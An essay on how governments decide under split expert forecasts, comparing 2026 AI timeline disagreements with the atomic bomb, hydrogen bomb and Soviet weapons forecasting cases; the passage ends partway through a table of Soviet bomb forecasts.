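# How governments act when expert forecasts of transformative technology are split

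## Split forecasts and the decisions governments take on them

Governments often have to decide what to do about a powerful new technology while experts disagree over whether it will work, when it will arrive and what it will do. American presidents faced this problem with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and governments now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). Expert forecasts are *split* when they differ enough to support different policies. Governments with split forecasts have variously followed the majority of their experts, followed a minority, planned for the highest estimate, and acted in stages as evidence came in, with mixed results.

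The AI forecasts of November 2026 show how widely people who follow the same evidence can disagree. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In the podcast conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked them how likely it is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that they become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

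Both men said that a workable plan is needed even at the lower figure, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may one day need a global treaty. They disagreed about how much to do now. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control of AI within a few years unless something slows the companies down substantially. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he favored having the United States adopt rules first and then invite China to match them. Other forecasts that month differed even more. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He gave a 1 in 3 chance that, if nothing slows AI down, a system powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

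### Four things experts disagree about

Experts can disagree about whether anyone can build a technology, when it will arrive, what it will do, and which outcomes matter most. People arguing about AI often fail to distinguish these disagreements.

Researchers disagree about whether present methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans, across a wide range of domains. Some researchers expect present methods to reach that level with more computing power and data. Others, such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that AGI will therefore need a different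 design.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about timing. They dispute whether AI systems with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data could use those resources so much more efficiently that ten years of progress would take about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. They also disagree about how well AIs that outnumber and outthink humans would treat people, and about how reassuring the good behavior of current models is.

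A person can accept one part of a forecast and reject another. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, identifies three claims in the view common among people who expect superintelligence soon: AI will automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Each claim covers both what will happen and how fast. Someone who agrees about what will happen but expects each step to take two or three times as long will want quite different policies.

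Forecasts cannot settle disagreements over which outcomes matter most, because those are disputes about values. In 1949, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined program "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years", but no member supported the all-out effort. Less than a month later Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, also put the odds at "better than a 50-50 chance" and urged President Truman to proceed at the highest priority (Strauss 1949, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*). An official paper printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* also gave better than even odds, with development taking at least three years.

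Six of the eight advisers who signed wrote that the bomb's dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. Strauss wrote that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. They also disagreed about some of the facts. Strauss thought two years might be enough to build the bomb, and he expected the Soviet Union to build one whatever the United States did, while the six hoped that American restraint would set an example. But a firmer forecast that the bomb would work would probably have made both sides surer of their positions, because both had based them on how powerful it would be.

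Sarma and colleagues point out that with AI, too, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may weigh security against innovation differently. Beliefs about history and technological change also divide people. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that these beliefs largely underlie the dispute over whether AGI will transform society, which comes before the dispute over whether that would be good. Two people who agree on every fact about current AI models can still disagree about whether to expect exponential progress to continue for decades. A minister who asks experts for a forecast and receives a recommendation therefore needs to find out how much of the recommendation is a forecast.

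### Capability, deployment and effect on society

Some apparent splits disappear once each forecaster states which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A *capability* exists when some AI system, perhaps only inside the company that made it, can do the task. *Deployment* comes when people build that capability into widely used products and work. The *effect on society* begins when productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states measurably change.

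Computer scientists tend to forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists tend to forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The wording of a question alone can shift the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

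Experts also disagree about how long the gaps between stages will last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory or a hospital around a new technology, so its rapid uptake is weak evidence about the pace of deep economic change. Still, very capable AI might help remove the obstacles to its own use, in which case electrification would be a poor guide.

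Different policies depend on different stages. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as someone can access it, so security rules have to depend on what models can do. Retraining programs for workers can wait for signs of change in the labor market. A government that ties both to a single date for "AGI" will probably introduce the security rules too late or the retraining programs too early. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

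### Overreaction, underreaction and false alarm

An *overreaction* is a response larger or earlier than the knowledge available at the time justified, and an *underreaction* is one that was smaller or later. A *false alarm* is a forecast of an event that did not happen, whether or not it was reasonable to prepare for it.

The political scientist Moshe Maor has studied both overreaction and underreaction. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) describes overreactions as policies that are "too much" or "too soon", or both. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) counts slow responses, insufficient responses and no response at all as underreaction. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines overreaction by its results, as a policy that imposes real or perceived social costs without offsetting benefits. This definition is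 harder to apply to decisions under uncertainty, because a sensible precaution against something that never happens can count as an overreaction. An article on crisis management published by the London School of Economics compares *expected* costs and benefits, which is closer to what a decision-maker can know. It also notes that governments sometimes deliberately choose a disproportionate response.

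Home insurance shows why a decision should be judged separately from its outcome. Suppose a family owns a $400,000 house, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that fire will destroy it this year. The average yearly loss is $2,000, and a policy that covers the house costs $2,500. The family buys it because losing the house would ruin them and paying the extra $500 would not. In 199 years out of 200 there is no fire, and the family ends up $2,500 worse off than if they had bought nothing, but buying the policy was still a good decision. Now suppose the policy costs $100,000. Buying it would be an overreaction, even if the house burned down that year and the policy left the family $300,000 better off than they would have been without it.

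The price of a precaution also determines whether a disagreement about the risk matters. Say one inspector puts the chance of fire at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in 10, which makes the average loss $2,000 or $40,000. If insurance costs $2,500, the family should buy it whichever inspector is right. At $20,000, the two estimates point to different decisions, so the family has a split forecast. The same applies to the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build the expertise to test AI systems whatever timeline they believe, and a measure that cheap probably makes sense at both 20% and 50%. A pause costs far more and might make sense only at 50%.

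Unlike fire insurance, many government measures aim to prevent the event that experts have forecast. If such a measure succeeds, the event does not happen, so success looks the same as a false alarm. Judging the measure requires an estimate of how much it changed the odds, which a forecast of 20% alone does not provide.

### Which side governments followed

The table sorts the main historical cases by which side governments followed and whether that side proved right, but half of the cases do not fit this classification.

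| Policy followed | Was that side right? | Case | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, at first | Yes | Atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Right that a bomb was feasible in wartime, wrong that Germany was close to one |
| Minority, in part | No | Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Other official estimates of Soviet missiles were too high as well |
| Majority | Yes | Ozone treaty, 1987 | Few scientists had held this view in 1974 |
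| Majority | No | First Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most American atomic scientists had guessed better in 1945 than officials did later |
| Majority | No (false alarm) | Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Advisers backed the vaccine as a precaution |
| *Does not fit* | – | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Similar odds on both sides, different values |
| *Does not fit* | – | Cuts to AI research, 1966 and 1973 | Critical reviewers against the researchers they assessed; right about the next few years, wrong about later decades |
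| *Does not fit* | – | Large AI programs of the 1980s | Nobody measured expert opinion; the programs missed their boldest goals |
| *Does not fit* | – | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Scientists acted before a majority had formed on the size of the danger |
| *Does not fit* | – | Quantum computers and encryption | Outcome still open |

Even the entries that fit depend on who counts as an expert. Fisher and Severini write that political leaders have often turned to computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers for advice on AI. If much of the argument is about how past technologies changed societies, historians and economists should be counted too, and the majority could shift. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for favoring knowledge of AI over skill at forecasting, or the reverse, because nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI.

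The answer also depends on whom the government asked. The 1949 committee attached a "majority annex" and a "minority annex" to its report, and both opposed the hydrogen bomb. They differed over whether the United States should renounce the weapon unconditionally or only if the Soviet government agreed to do the same. None of the committee members who signed supported an all-out program. A ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and missed the meeting. The minority that Truman followed in 1950 consisted of Strauss and others outside the committee.

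Secrecy makes expert opinion even harder to measure. During the Second World War, most physicists knew nothing of the work on the atomic bomb, so a poll of them would mostly have measured the opinions of people who lacked the relevant facts. AI companies publish much more than the wartime laboratories did, but, as Sarma and colleagues note, the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is in the companies' internal records. Outsiders cannot see those records, and the employees who can have commercial reasons to emphasize progress.

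### Why famous cases cannot show how often minorities are right

Writers who want to show that experts miss great changes usually cite the same few stories. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power, which provoked Leo Szilard into conceiving the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. Enrico Fermi later called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, said he meant about ten percent. Events with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the evidence well, but we would need many more of his forecasts to find out.

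These stories survive because they are surprising. If dissenting experts made 1,000 forecasts about new technologies over a century and 20 came true, historians would write about those 20. If 500 came true, historians would still retell only the most striking couple of dozen. A reader who knows only the famous cases therefore cannot tell a success rate of 2% from one of 50%. That reader would also need to count the forgotten dissenters who were wrong and the many unremarkable occasions when the majority was right.

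Famous false alarms are also a biased sample. The 1976 swine flu program became a standard warning against haste because it ended in embarrassment, while precautions that cost little and proved unnecessary have mostly been forgotten. To estimate how often either side is right, researchers would need a list of forecasts written down in advance and chosen without regard to how they turned out. The cases in the table do not come from such a list. They are better evidence of what a particular government knew when it chose, and why it trusted some experts over others.

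## Following a minority because a rival might come first: the atomic and hydrogen bombs

Between 1941 and 1950, American presidents twice began a huge weapons program that many well-informed scientists had doubted or opposed. Both times, a major reason was the fear that an enemy would get the weapon first. The doubters of 1939 thought an atomic bomb was impractical, while the hydrogen bomb's opponents ten years later thought it would probably work but did not want it built.

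### From tons of uranium to a pound

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. By April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had found that each split releases enough new neutrons to split more atoms, so a chain reaction was possible in principle. A bomb would also need a *critical mass* of uranium, a lump large enough that neutrons split new atoms faster than they escape.

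The first estimates of the critical mass were far too high for a bomber to carry. In May 1939, Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published a figure of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back. One form of uranium, uranium-235, splits much more readily, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that making a bomb would mean turning the whole United States into a factory. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the cost depended on the product of two poorly known numbers, the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needed and the work it took to separate each kilogram. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the cost could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

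In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, drastically cut estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need. Physicists had tended to assume that slow neutrons would drive the reaction, because uranium absorbs them more easily. But a slow reaction would heat the uranium and push it apart before much of it had split. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, wrote that earlier arguments against a bomb had overlooked the possibility of using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. That reaction would finish before the metal flew apart. They put the critical size at about one pound and the explosion as equivalent to about 1,000 tons of dynamite.

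Frisch and Peierls's estimate of a one-pound critical mass turned out to be much too low. They had named the critical size as their only real uncertainty and proposed settling it by separating a small amount of uranium-235 and taking measurements on it.

Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that anyone in Germany had thought of the same kind of bomb, but they reasoned that German scientists might well have, since the relevant data were all in print. They thought that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb and that the best reply would be the threat to use another one. Separating the uranium would take several months even in the best case, so Britain could not wait until Germany was known to have the weapon. This is an argument about lead time, the time a protective measure takes from decision to full effect. It holds even if a German bomb is unlikely, provided facing one without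 a British bomb would be bad enough.

They also suggested ways to check whether Germany was working on a bomb. British agents could look for unusual purchases of uranium and find out what Klaus Clusius, the inventor of the best separation method, was doing. Britain and the United States were acting on the fear of a German bomb, but according to Ord they did surprisingly little spying on the German program until after the Normandy landings of 1944.

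### The British report and the American delay

The memorandum reached Sir Henry Tizard, who headed a government committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group, code-named MAUD, to look into it. Officials barred Frisch and Peierls from membership because they were refugees, but Thomson took them on as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

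The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote in July 1941 that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to separate the uranium-235 for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries, a large manufacturer, thought a plant could supply enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944. The committee wanted the work to have the highest priority but saw no need for very large spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant.

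The members also argued that a rival might build the bomb first. They knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a substance useful in nuclear research, and they thought that the British approach would occur to any capable physicist. They added a reason that did not depend on Germany. Even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, the effort would not be wasted, because no nation would want to risk being without such a weapon.

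The United States had started earlier but done less. President Franklin Roosevelt backed uranium research in response to an August 1939 letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard. The work then went to a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. By the spring of 1940, experiments had still not shown whether a chain reaction was possible, according to Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. American scientists concentrated on nuclear power, and Ord finds that for two years they did not consider a bomb driven by fast neutrons.

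The physicist Arthur Compton chaired a National Academy of Sciences review panel. His early *Report of the Uranium Committee* suggested that the quickest military use might be scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, which could not happen before 1943. Another use was powering submarines. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, was disappointed by the panel's report of July 11, 1941. Several days later, he and his deputy James Conant received a draft of the British report, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

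Briggs had received the British findings too, but filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed for action. On November 6 the academy panel submitted a new report, this time on the bomb itself. The panel called an explosion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be" (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It expected that every possible effort would produce bombs in significant numbers within three or four years.

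The two reports gave quite different estimates, and the actual program differed from both.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 per bomb | About 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | 64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235; less than half would have been enough |
| Destructive effect per kg, in TNT | About 160 tons | About 30 tons | Total energy of about 200 tons per kg of uranium |
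| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | $50 million to $100 million | At least $870 million |
| Date | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Late 1944 to late 1945 | August 1945 |

The outcomes in the table are Ord's figures for the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Both groups grossly underestimated the cost, but the academy panel came closer, and its forecast of the date was remarkably accurate.

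Bush took the case to Roosevelt, who in 1941 told him to make a successful bomb a top priority. By then the forecast behind the decision was no longer a minority view among the government's own advisers, because all ten members of the academy panel had approved it. American spending on the program then rose from $15 million in its first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three.

### Why the British report persuaded the Americans

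The British report may have succeeded because American physicists could check its numbers. Respect for its authors was not enough, since the committee included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and Briggs still did nothing with the report. Frisch and Peierls had little standing and could not even join the committee that their memorandum had prompted, but other physicists accepted their central idea after redoing the calculation.

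The academy panel also redid the British work. Compton and Enrico Fermi separately estimated how much of the uranium would split before the bomb blew itself apart, and their results agreed well with a British calculation. Robert Oppenheimer got a figure about ten times higher, but the panel thought he had probably neglected something. The panel also rejected a British estimate of how destructive the blast would be and used one several times smaller per kilogram.

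These disagreements did not affect the decision. Even on the lower estimate, the panel expected bombs to become about 10,000 times more destructive. The difference between a bomb that needs 2 kg and one that needs 100 kg is large by the standards of physics, but an aircraft can carry either amount. The earlier dispute, between one pound and 13 tons, had been about whether a bomb was possible at all.

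Some important numbers could not be checked. The MAUD Committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, and the academy panel needed samples of uranium-235 that did not yet exist. The cost estimates were little more than guesses. The calculations probably did persuade the physicists, but only after Oliphant took them to people who could reach the president. A minority with equally good numbers might have failed without someone to do this.

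### Germany hears a similar timetable and stops

German officials started a secret uranium project in the spring of 1939, before either Britain or the United States had a serious program. In June 1942 Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg and other physicists to discuss it. Speer wrote in his memoirs, *Inside the Third Reich*, that Heisenberg saw no theoretical obstacle to a bomb but thought production would take at least two years, even with maximum support. When Speer asked again later, the physicists told him not to count on anything for three or four years. He abandoned the bomb project that autumn, but smaller-scale reactor research continued.

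Three or four years was longer than the MAUD Committee had estimated, but it was what the academy panel had told the American government seven months earlier. The two governments made opposite decisions based on the same timetable. Germany was already fighting on several fronts and wanted weapons that would help soon. The Americans were able to plan for a long war, and they were afraid of a German bomb. German leaders do not seem to have feared an American one as much.

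The advisers also asked for different amounts of money. Speer recalled that the German physicists requested so little that he offered them more, and that they could not use it. The academy panel asked for several million dollars immediately and warned that perhaps $130 million would be needed later. A minister who is told that a weapon could decide the war, but is asked only for a modest research grant, may reasonably conclude that the scientists do not expect much. Speer's account comes from a memoir he wrote long after the war, when he had a reputation to repair, and historians still argue about how hard Heisenberg tried to build a bomb.

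### How fear of a rival changes the calculation

A simple calculation shows why a rival makes a minority forecast so powerful. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon is feasible, and *q* the chance that, if it is, a rival will get it first unless the government acts. Let *L* be the loss from facing that rival without the weapon, *r* the share of that loss that the government's own program would prevent, and *C* the program's cost. Leaving aside any other benefits, the program is worth starting if

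*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that a weapons program costs 10 units and that facing an armed rival would mean a loss of 1,000. Suppose also that the program would prevent 80% of that loss, and that the rival has a 50% chance of coming first. The program is then worth starting if the weapon has more than a 2.5% chance of working. A skeptic who puts that chance at 10% and a believer who puts it at 60% should both support it, despite their disagreement. If the chance that the rival comes first is only 5%, the threshold rises to 25%, and only the believer should support the program.

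The chance that a rival will build the weapon first matters as much as the chance that the weapon will work, and governments usually know less about the rival. In 1941 hundreds of pages of physics supported the estimate that a bomb was feasible, but the estimate of German progress rested on some purchases of heavy water and the belief that German physicists were capable. People who argue from the fear of a rival, as many now do about China and AI, need evidence about the rival as well as about the technology.

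The formula also leaves out the effect of one's own plans on a rival's. A program started out of fear of Germany helped the Soviet Union, a later rival, to catch up. Soviet spies obtained a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about when most American scientists learned of it. By early 1942 Soviet leaders knew that several countries were working on a bomb, and they expanded their own program that year. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

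Roosevelt may still have been right. He knew that German scientists had discovered fission, and a German monopoly on atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. Before Germany's defeat, hardly any scientist in the American program objected to building the bomb, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). But the fear that Germany would build one first was mistaken, and the program continued after that reason had gone. In 1949 the Soviet Union was a real rival, and many of the same scientists disagreed about whether that was reason enough to build the hydrogen bomb.

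### Advisers who expected the hydrogen bomb to work

A hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super", releases energy by fusing light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb ignites this fuel. Because deuterium is cheap, a designer who worked out how to ignite it could make the explosion almost as large as desired.

American physicists had been discussing the hydrogen bomb since 1942, and most of them had changed their minds about it, some more than once. Any count of the experts for and against it would therefore have depended on when it was taken. Fermi supported the weapon during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, urged work on it from early 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949. Galison and Bernstein found that Edward Teller was the most consistent supporter.

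The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made it urgent to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. On October 5 Lewis Strauss urged his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission to pursue one with an effort comparable to the wartime atomic project. Teller, Lawrence, the physicist Luis Alvarez and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, lobbied for the same thing. The commission referred the matter to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

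The General Advisory Committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even, but explained why it could not be more definite. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that is hard to produce. Only a full test would show whether a design worked, and many might be necessary. The six members who signed the majority annex added that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon, or that the Soviet Union would produce one within ten years.

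Critics later accused Oppenheimer's committee of exaggerating the technical difficulties to strengthen a moral objection. York (1975) rejects this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He thinks the committee could hardly have been more positive about the chances of success, given what anyone knew in 1949.

The committee objected mainly because it expected each hydrogen bomb to destroy hundreds of square miles, which made it a weapon for killing civilians. Six members feared that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and the other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, said much the same in their minority annex. The committee still wanted more atomic bombs, new types for use on the battlefield, and tests of "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic explosion more efficient.

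The committee's majority also answered the rival argument. They wrote that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from building the weapon, and that if Soviet leaders used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the formula above, they thought *r* was close to zero. In the earlier example, a program that prevented only 1% of the loss instead of 80% would not be worth its cost even if the weapon was certain to work.

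Fermi and Rabi suggested asking other countries to pledge not to develop the bomb. They thought foreign instruments could probably detect a test, so the pledge would not depend entirely on trust.

### Truman asks whether the Russians can do it

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb, but they agreed on the technical premises, which Lilienthal (1949) sent to President Truman on the commission's behalf in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. They agreed that the Soviet Union could probably develop the weapon in about the same time as the United States, that American detectors would pick up the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not add much to the area that the United States could already destroy.

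Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. He wanted an early review of the decision because he doubted that even the wisest people could predict events. On the other side, Gordon Dean argued that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the weapon if that failed.

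Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They also wrote that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it. Two days after that, Strauss warned Truman that a Soviet program might already be "well along to completion". He gave no evidence of such a program, but inferred that one could exist from the skill of Soviet scientists and how long the idea had been around.

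Truman asked three officials for a recommendation: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in *The New York Review of Books* (1982). By his account, the three met only twice, and Truman had already found the Joint Chiefs' paper convincing by January 19, 1950. They met with him for seven minutes on January 31. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

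Formally, this was a decision to proceed in stages. In a letter in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, Truman (1950) told the commission to determine whether the weapon was feasible, with the scale and pace of the work to be agreed with the Defense Department. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". The three officials had asked whether a feasibility program would prejudge the larger decisions, in a passage reproduced in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

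As a concession to Johnson, Acheson had already removed a paragraph that would have explicitly deferred the decision on development. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, although nobody had yet shown that it was feasible.

Truman asked about *q*, the chance that the rival would succeed. His advisers mostly disagreed about how much worse off the United States would be if it started later, which he did not ask. The Joint Chiefs and the General Advisory Committee could both have answered yes to his question and still given opposite advice.

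### A correct forecast based on a design that failed

The design that physicists had in mind in 1949 did not work. Its hardest step was to light one end of a cylinder of deuterium and have the reaction burn along its length. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, had worried since early 1944 that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly. Adding tritium would make the deuterium easier to light, but calculations in 1950 made the scheme look steadily worse. In August, seven months after Truman's announcement, it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950).

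In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the solution, an arrangement in which a small atomic explosion could ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel. They found it during the final calculations for a test, code-named George, that the government had ordered in response to the Soviet bomb. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded Mike, the first device built on their idea. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons.

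The committee had given the weapon a better than even chance of being produced within five years, and the Mike test came three years later. Mike used liquid deuterium, which made it impractical as a weapon, but in March 1954, still within the five years, the United States tested a 15-megaton device that it could readily adapt for delivery by aircraft. Strauss's estimate of about two years was too short.

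The committee was therefore right about the result but had the wrong design in mind. That does not make the forecast a lucky guess, because the members had not tied it to one design and had written that success would need "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem". They may have been allowing for an invention that nobody could yet describe. Still, one correct forecast cannot show whether their odds were good, and someone who had studied only the 1949 design would have had sound reasons to give lower odds.

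### Would waiting have been dangerous?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, used the record of tests to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs.

The Soviet Union first tested a bomb involving fusion on August 12, 1953. It had a yield of a few hundred thousand tons of TNT, and its design could not be scaled up without limit. The United States had already tested an ordinary atomic bomb with a yield of 500,000 tons in November 1952, so the Soviet device would have put the two countries roughly level. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb, with a yield of a few megatons, on November 23, 1955.

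In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested that bomb in November 1955, and the United States would have started a crash program after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. If that program had taken as long as the real one did after Truman's decision, it would have produced an explosion like Mike in April 1956, five months after the Soviet one. York thought it might have taken less time, because computers were much better by then and American scientists would have had results from boosted bombs.

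He thought a gap of a few months would have mattered little, because a country usually needs years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal. The United States also had more capacity to produce weapons and a large stock of atomic bombs. He thought it more likely that the Soviet test would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists had learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and the test's fallout might have given them clues about how the design worked.

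In return for this small risk, the United States would have gained a chance to delay hydrogen bombs or prevent them altogether. York thought the chance was much less than even, but that the benefit was large enough to justify the risk.

The most doubtful part of York's argument is his assumption about how quickly a later American crash program would have succeeded. Teller and Ulam found their design while working on a test in the program York would have cancelled, and a later team might have needed more or less time. York reasonably answers that the later team would have had better computers, but that does not guarantee it would have finished on time.

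Later evidence about the Soviet program also counts against some of the hopes for restraint. Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet work on hydrogen bombs in 1948, well before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have taken an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness. Yuli Khariton, the chief scientist of the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that his colleagues had learned nothing useful from Mike's fallout.

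Sakharov's account makes it very unlikely that American restraint would have persuaded Stalin to hold back, as the committee's majority had hoped. It weakens York's case less, because York already assumed that Stalin would go ahead. Khariton's statement makes York's prediction of a long Soviet delay less convincing and the worst plausible case more likely, but York argued that the United States would have been safe in that case too.

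Bundy accepted York's technical argument but rejected its political conclusion. No president, he thought, could have held back and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough without terrible political damage. He believed Truman had made the right decision on the evidence available. York also relied on test dates that nobody could have known in January 1950, when Strauss's warning of an advanced Soviet program was impossible to disprove. Given what Truman could have known, a program to find out whether the bomb would work is hard to call an overreaction. The case for the all-out order in March is weaker, because Truman already had the commission's view that it would detect a Soviet test and that hydrogen bombs might add little by 1956.

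The United States also had a middle option between renouncing the hydrogen bomb and racing to build it. It could have proposed that neither side test one, while both continued theoretical work. Nobody could be sure of having the weapon without a test, and other countries could detect a test without inspectors. Bundy saw the core of this idea in Fermi and Rabi's annex. But nobody asked the two men to develop it, and the committee kept its advice secret while supporters of the bomb lobbied. Truman never received the proposal. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted it.

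The offer had to come before the first test, because afterwards one side would have known that the weapon worked. Vannevar Bush saw this in early 1952 and privately took his concern as far as Acheson. By then the preparations had gone so well technically, and had so much political support, that Acheson did not try to stop them. The Mike test went ahead that November.

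## Estimating a rival's timetable: the first Soviet atomic bomb and the missile gap

The American government badly misjudged the pace of Soviet weapons programs twice in the early Cold War, first underestimating it and then overestimating it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years before the date the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought most probable. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four.

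### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic project, knew more about building a bomb than almost anyone, yet in three months of 1945 he gave three forecasts of when the Soviets would have one, ranging from 5 years to 20. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects the forecasts of Groves and the scientists, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of the intelligence agencies.

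| When | Forecaster | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952–1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves | 1950–1965, depending on effort and secrecy |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960–1965, if the work was completely secret |
| 1946 | Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates (later the CIA's) | 1950–1953 |
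| December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| July 1948 and July 1949 | CIA and other American agencies | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

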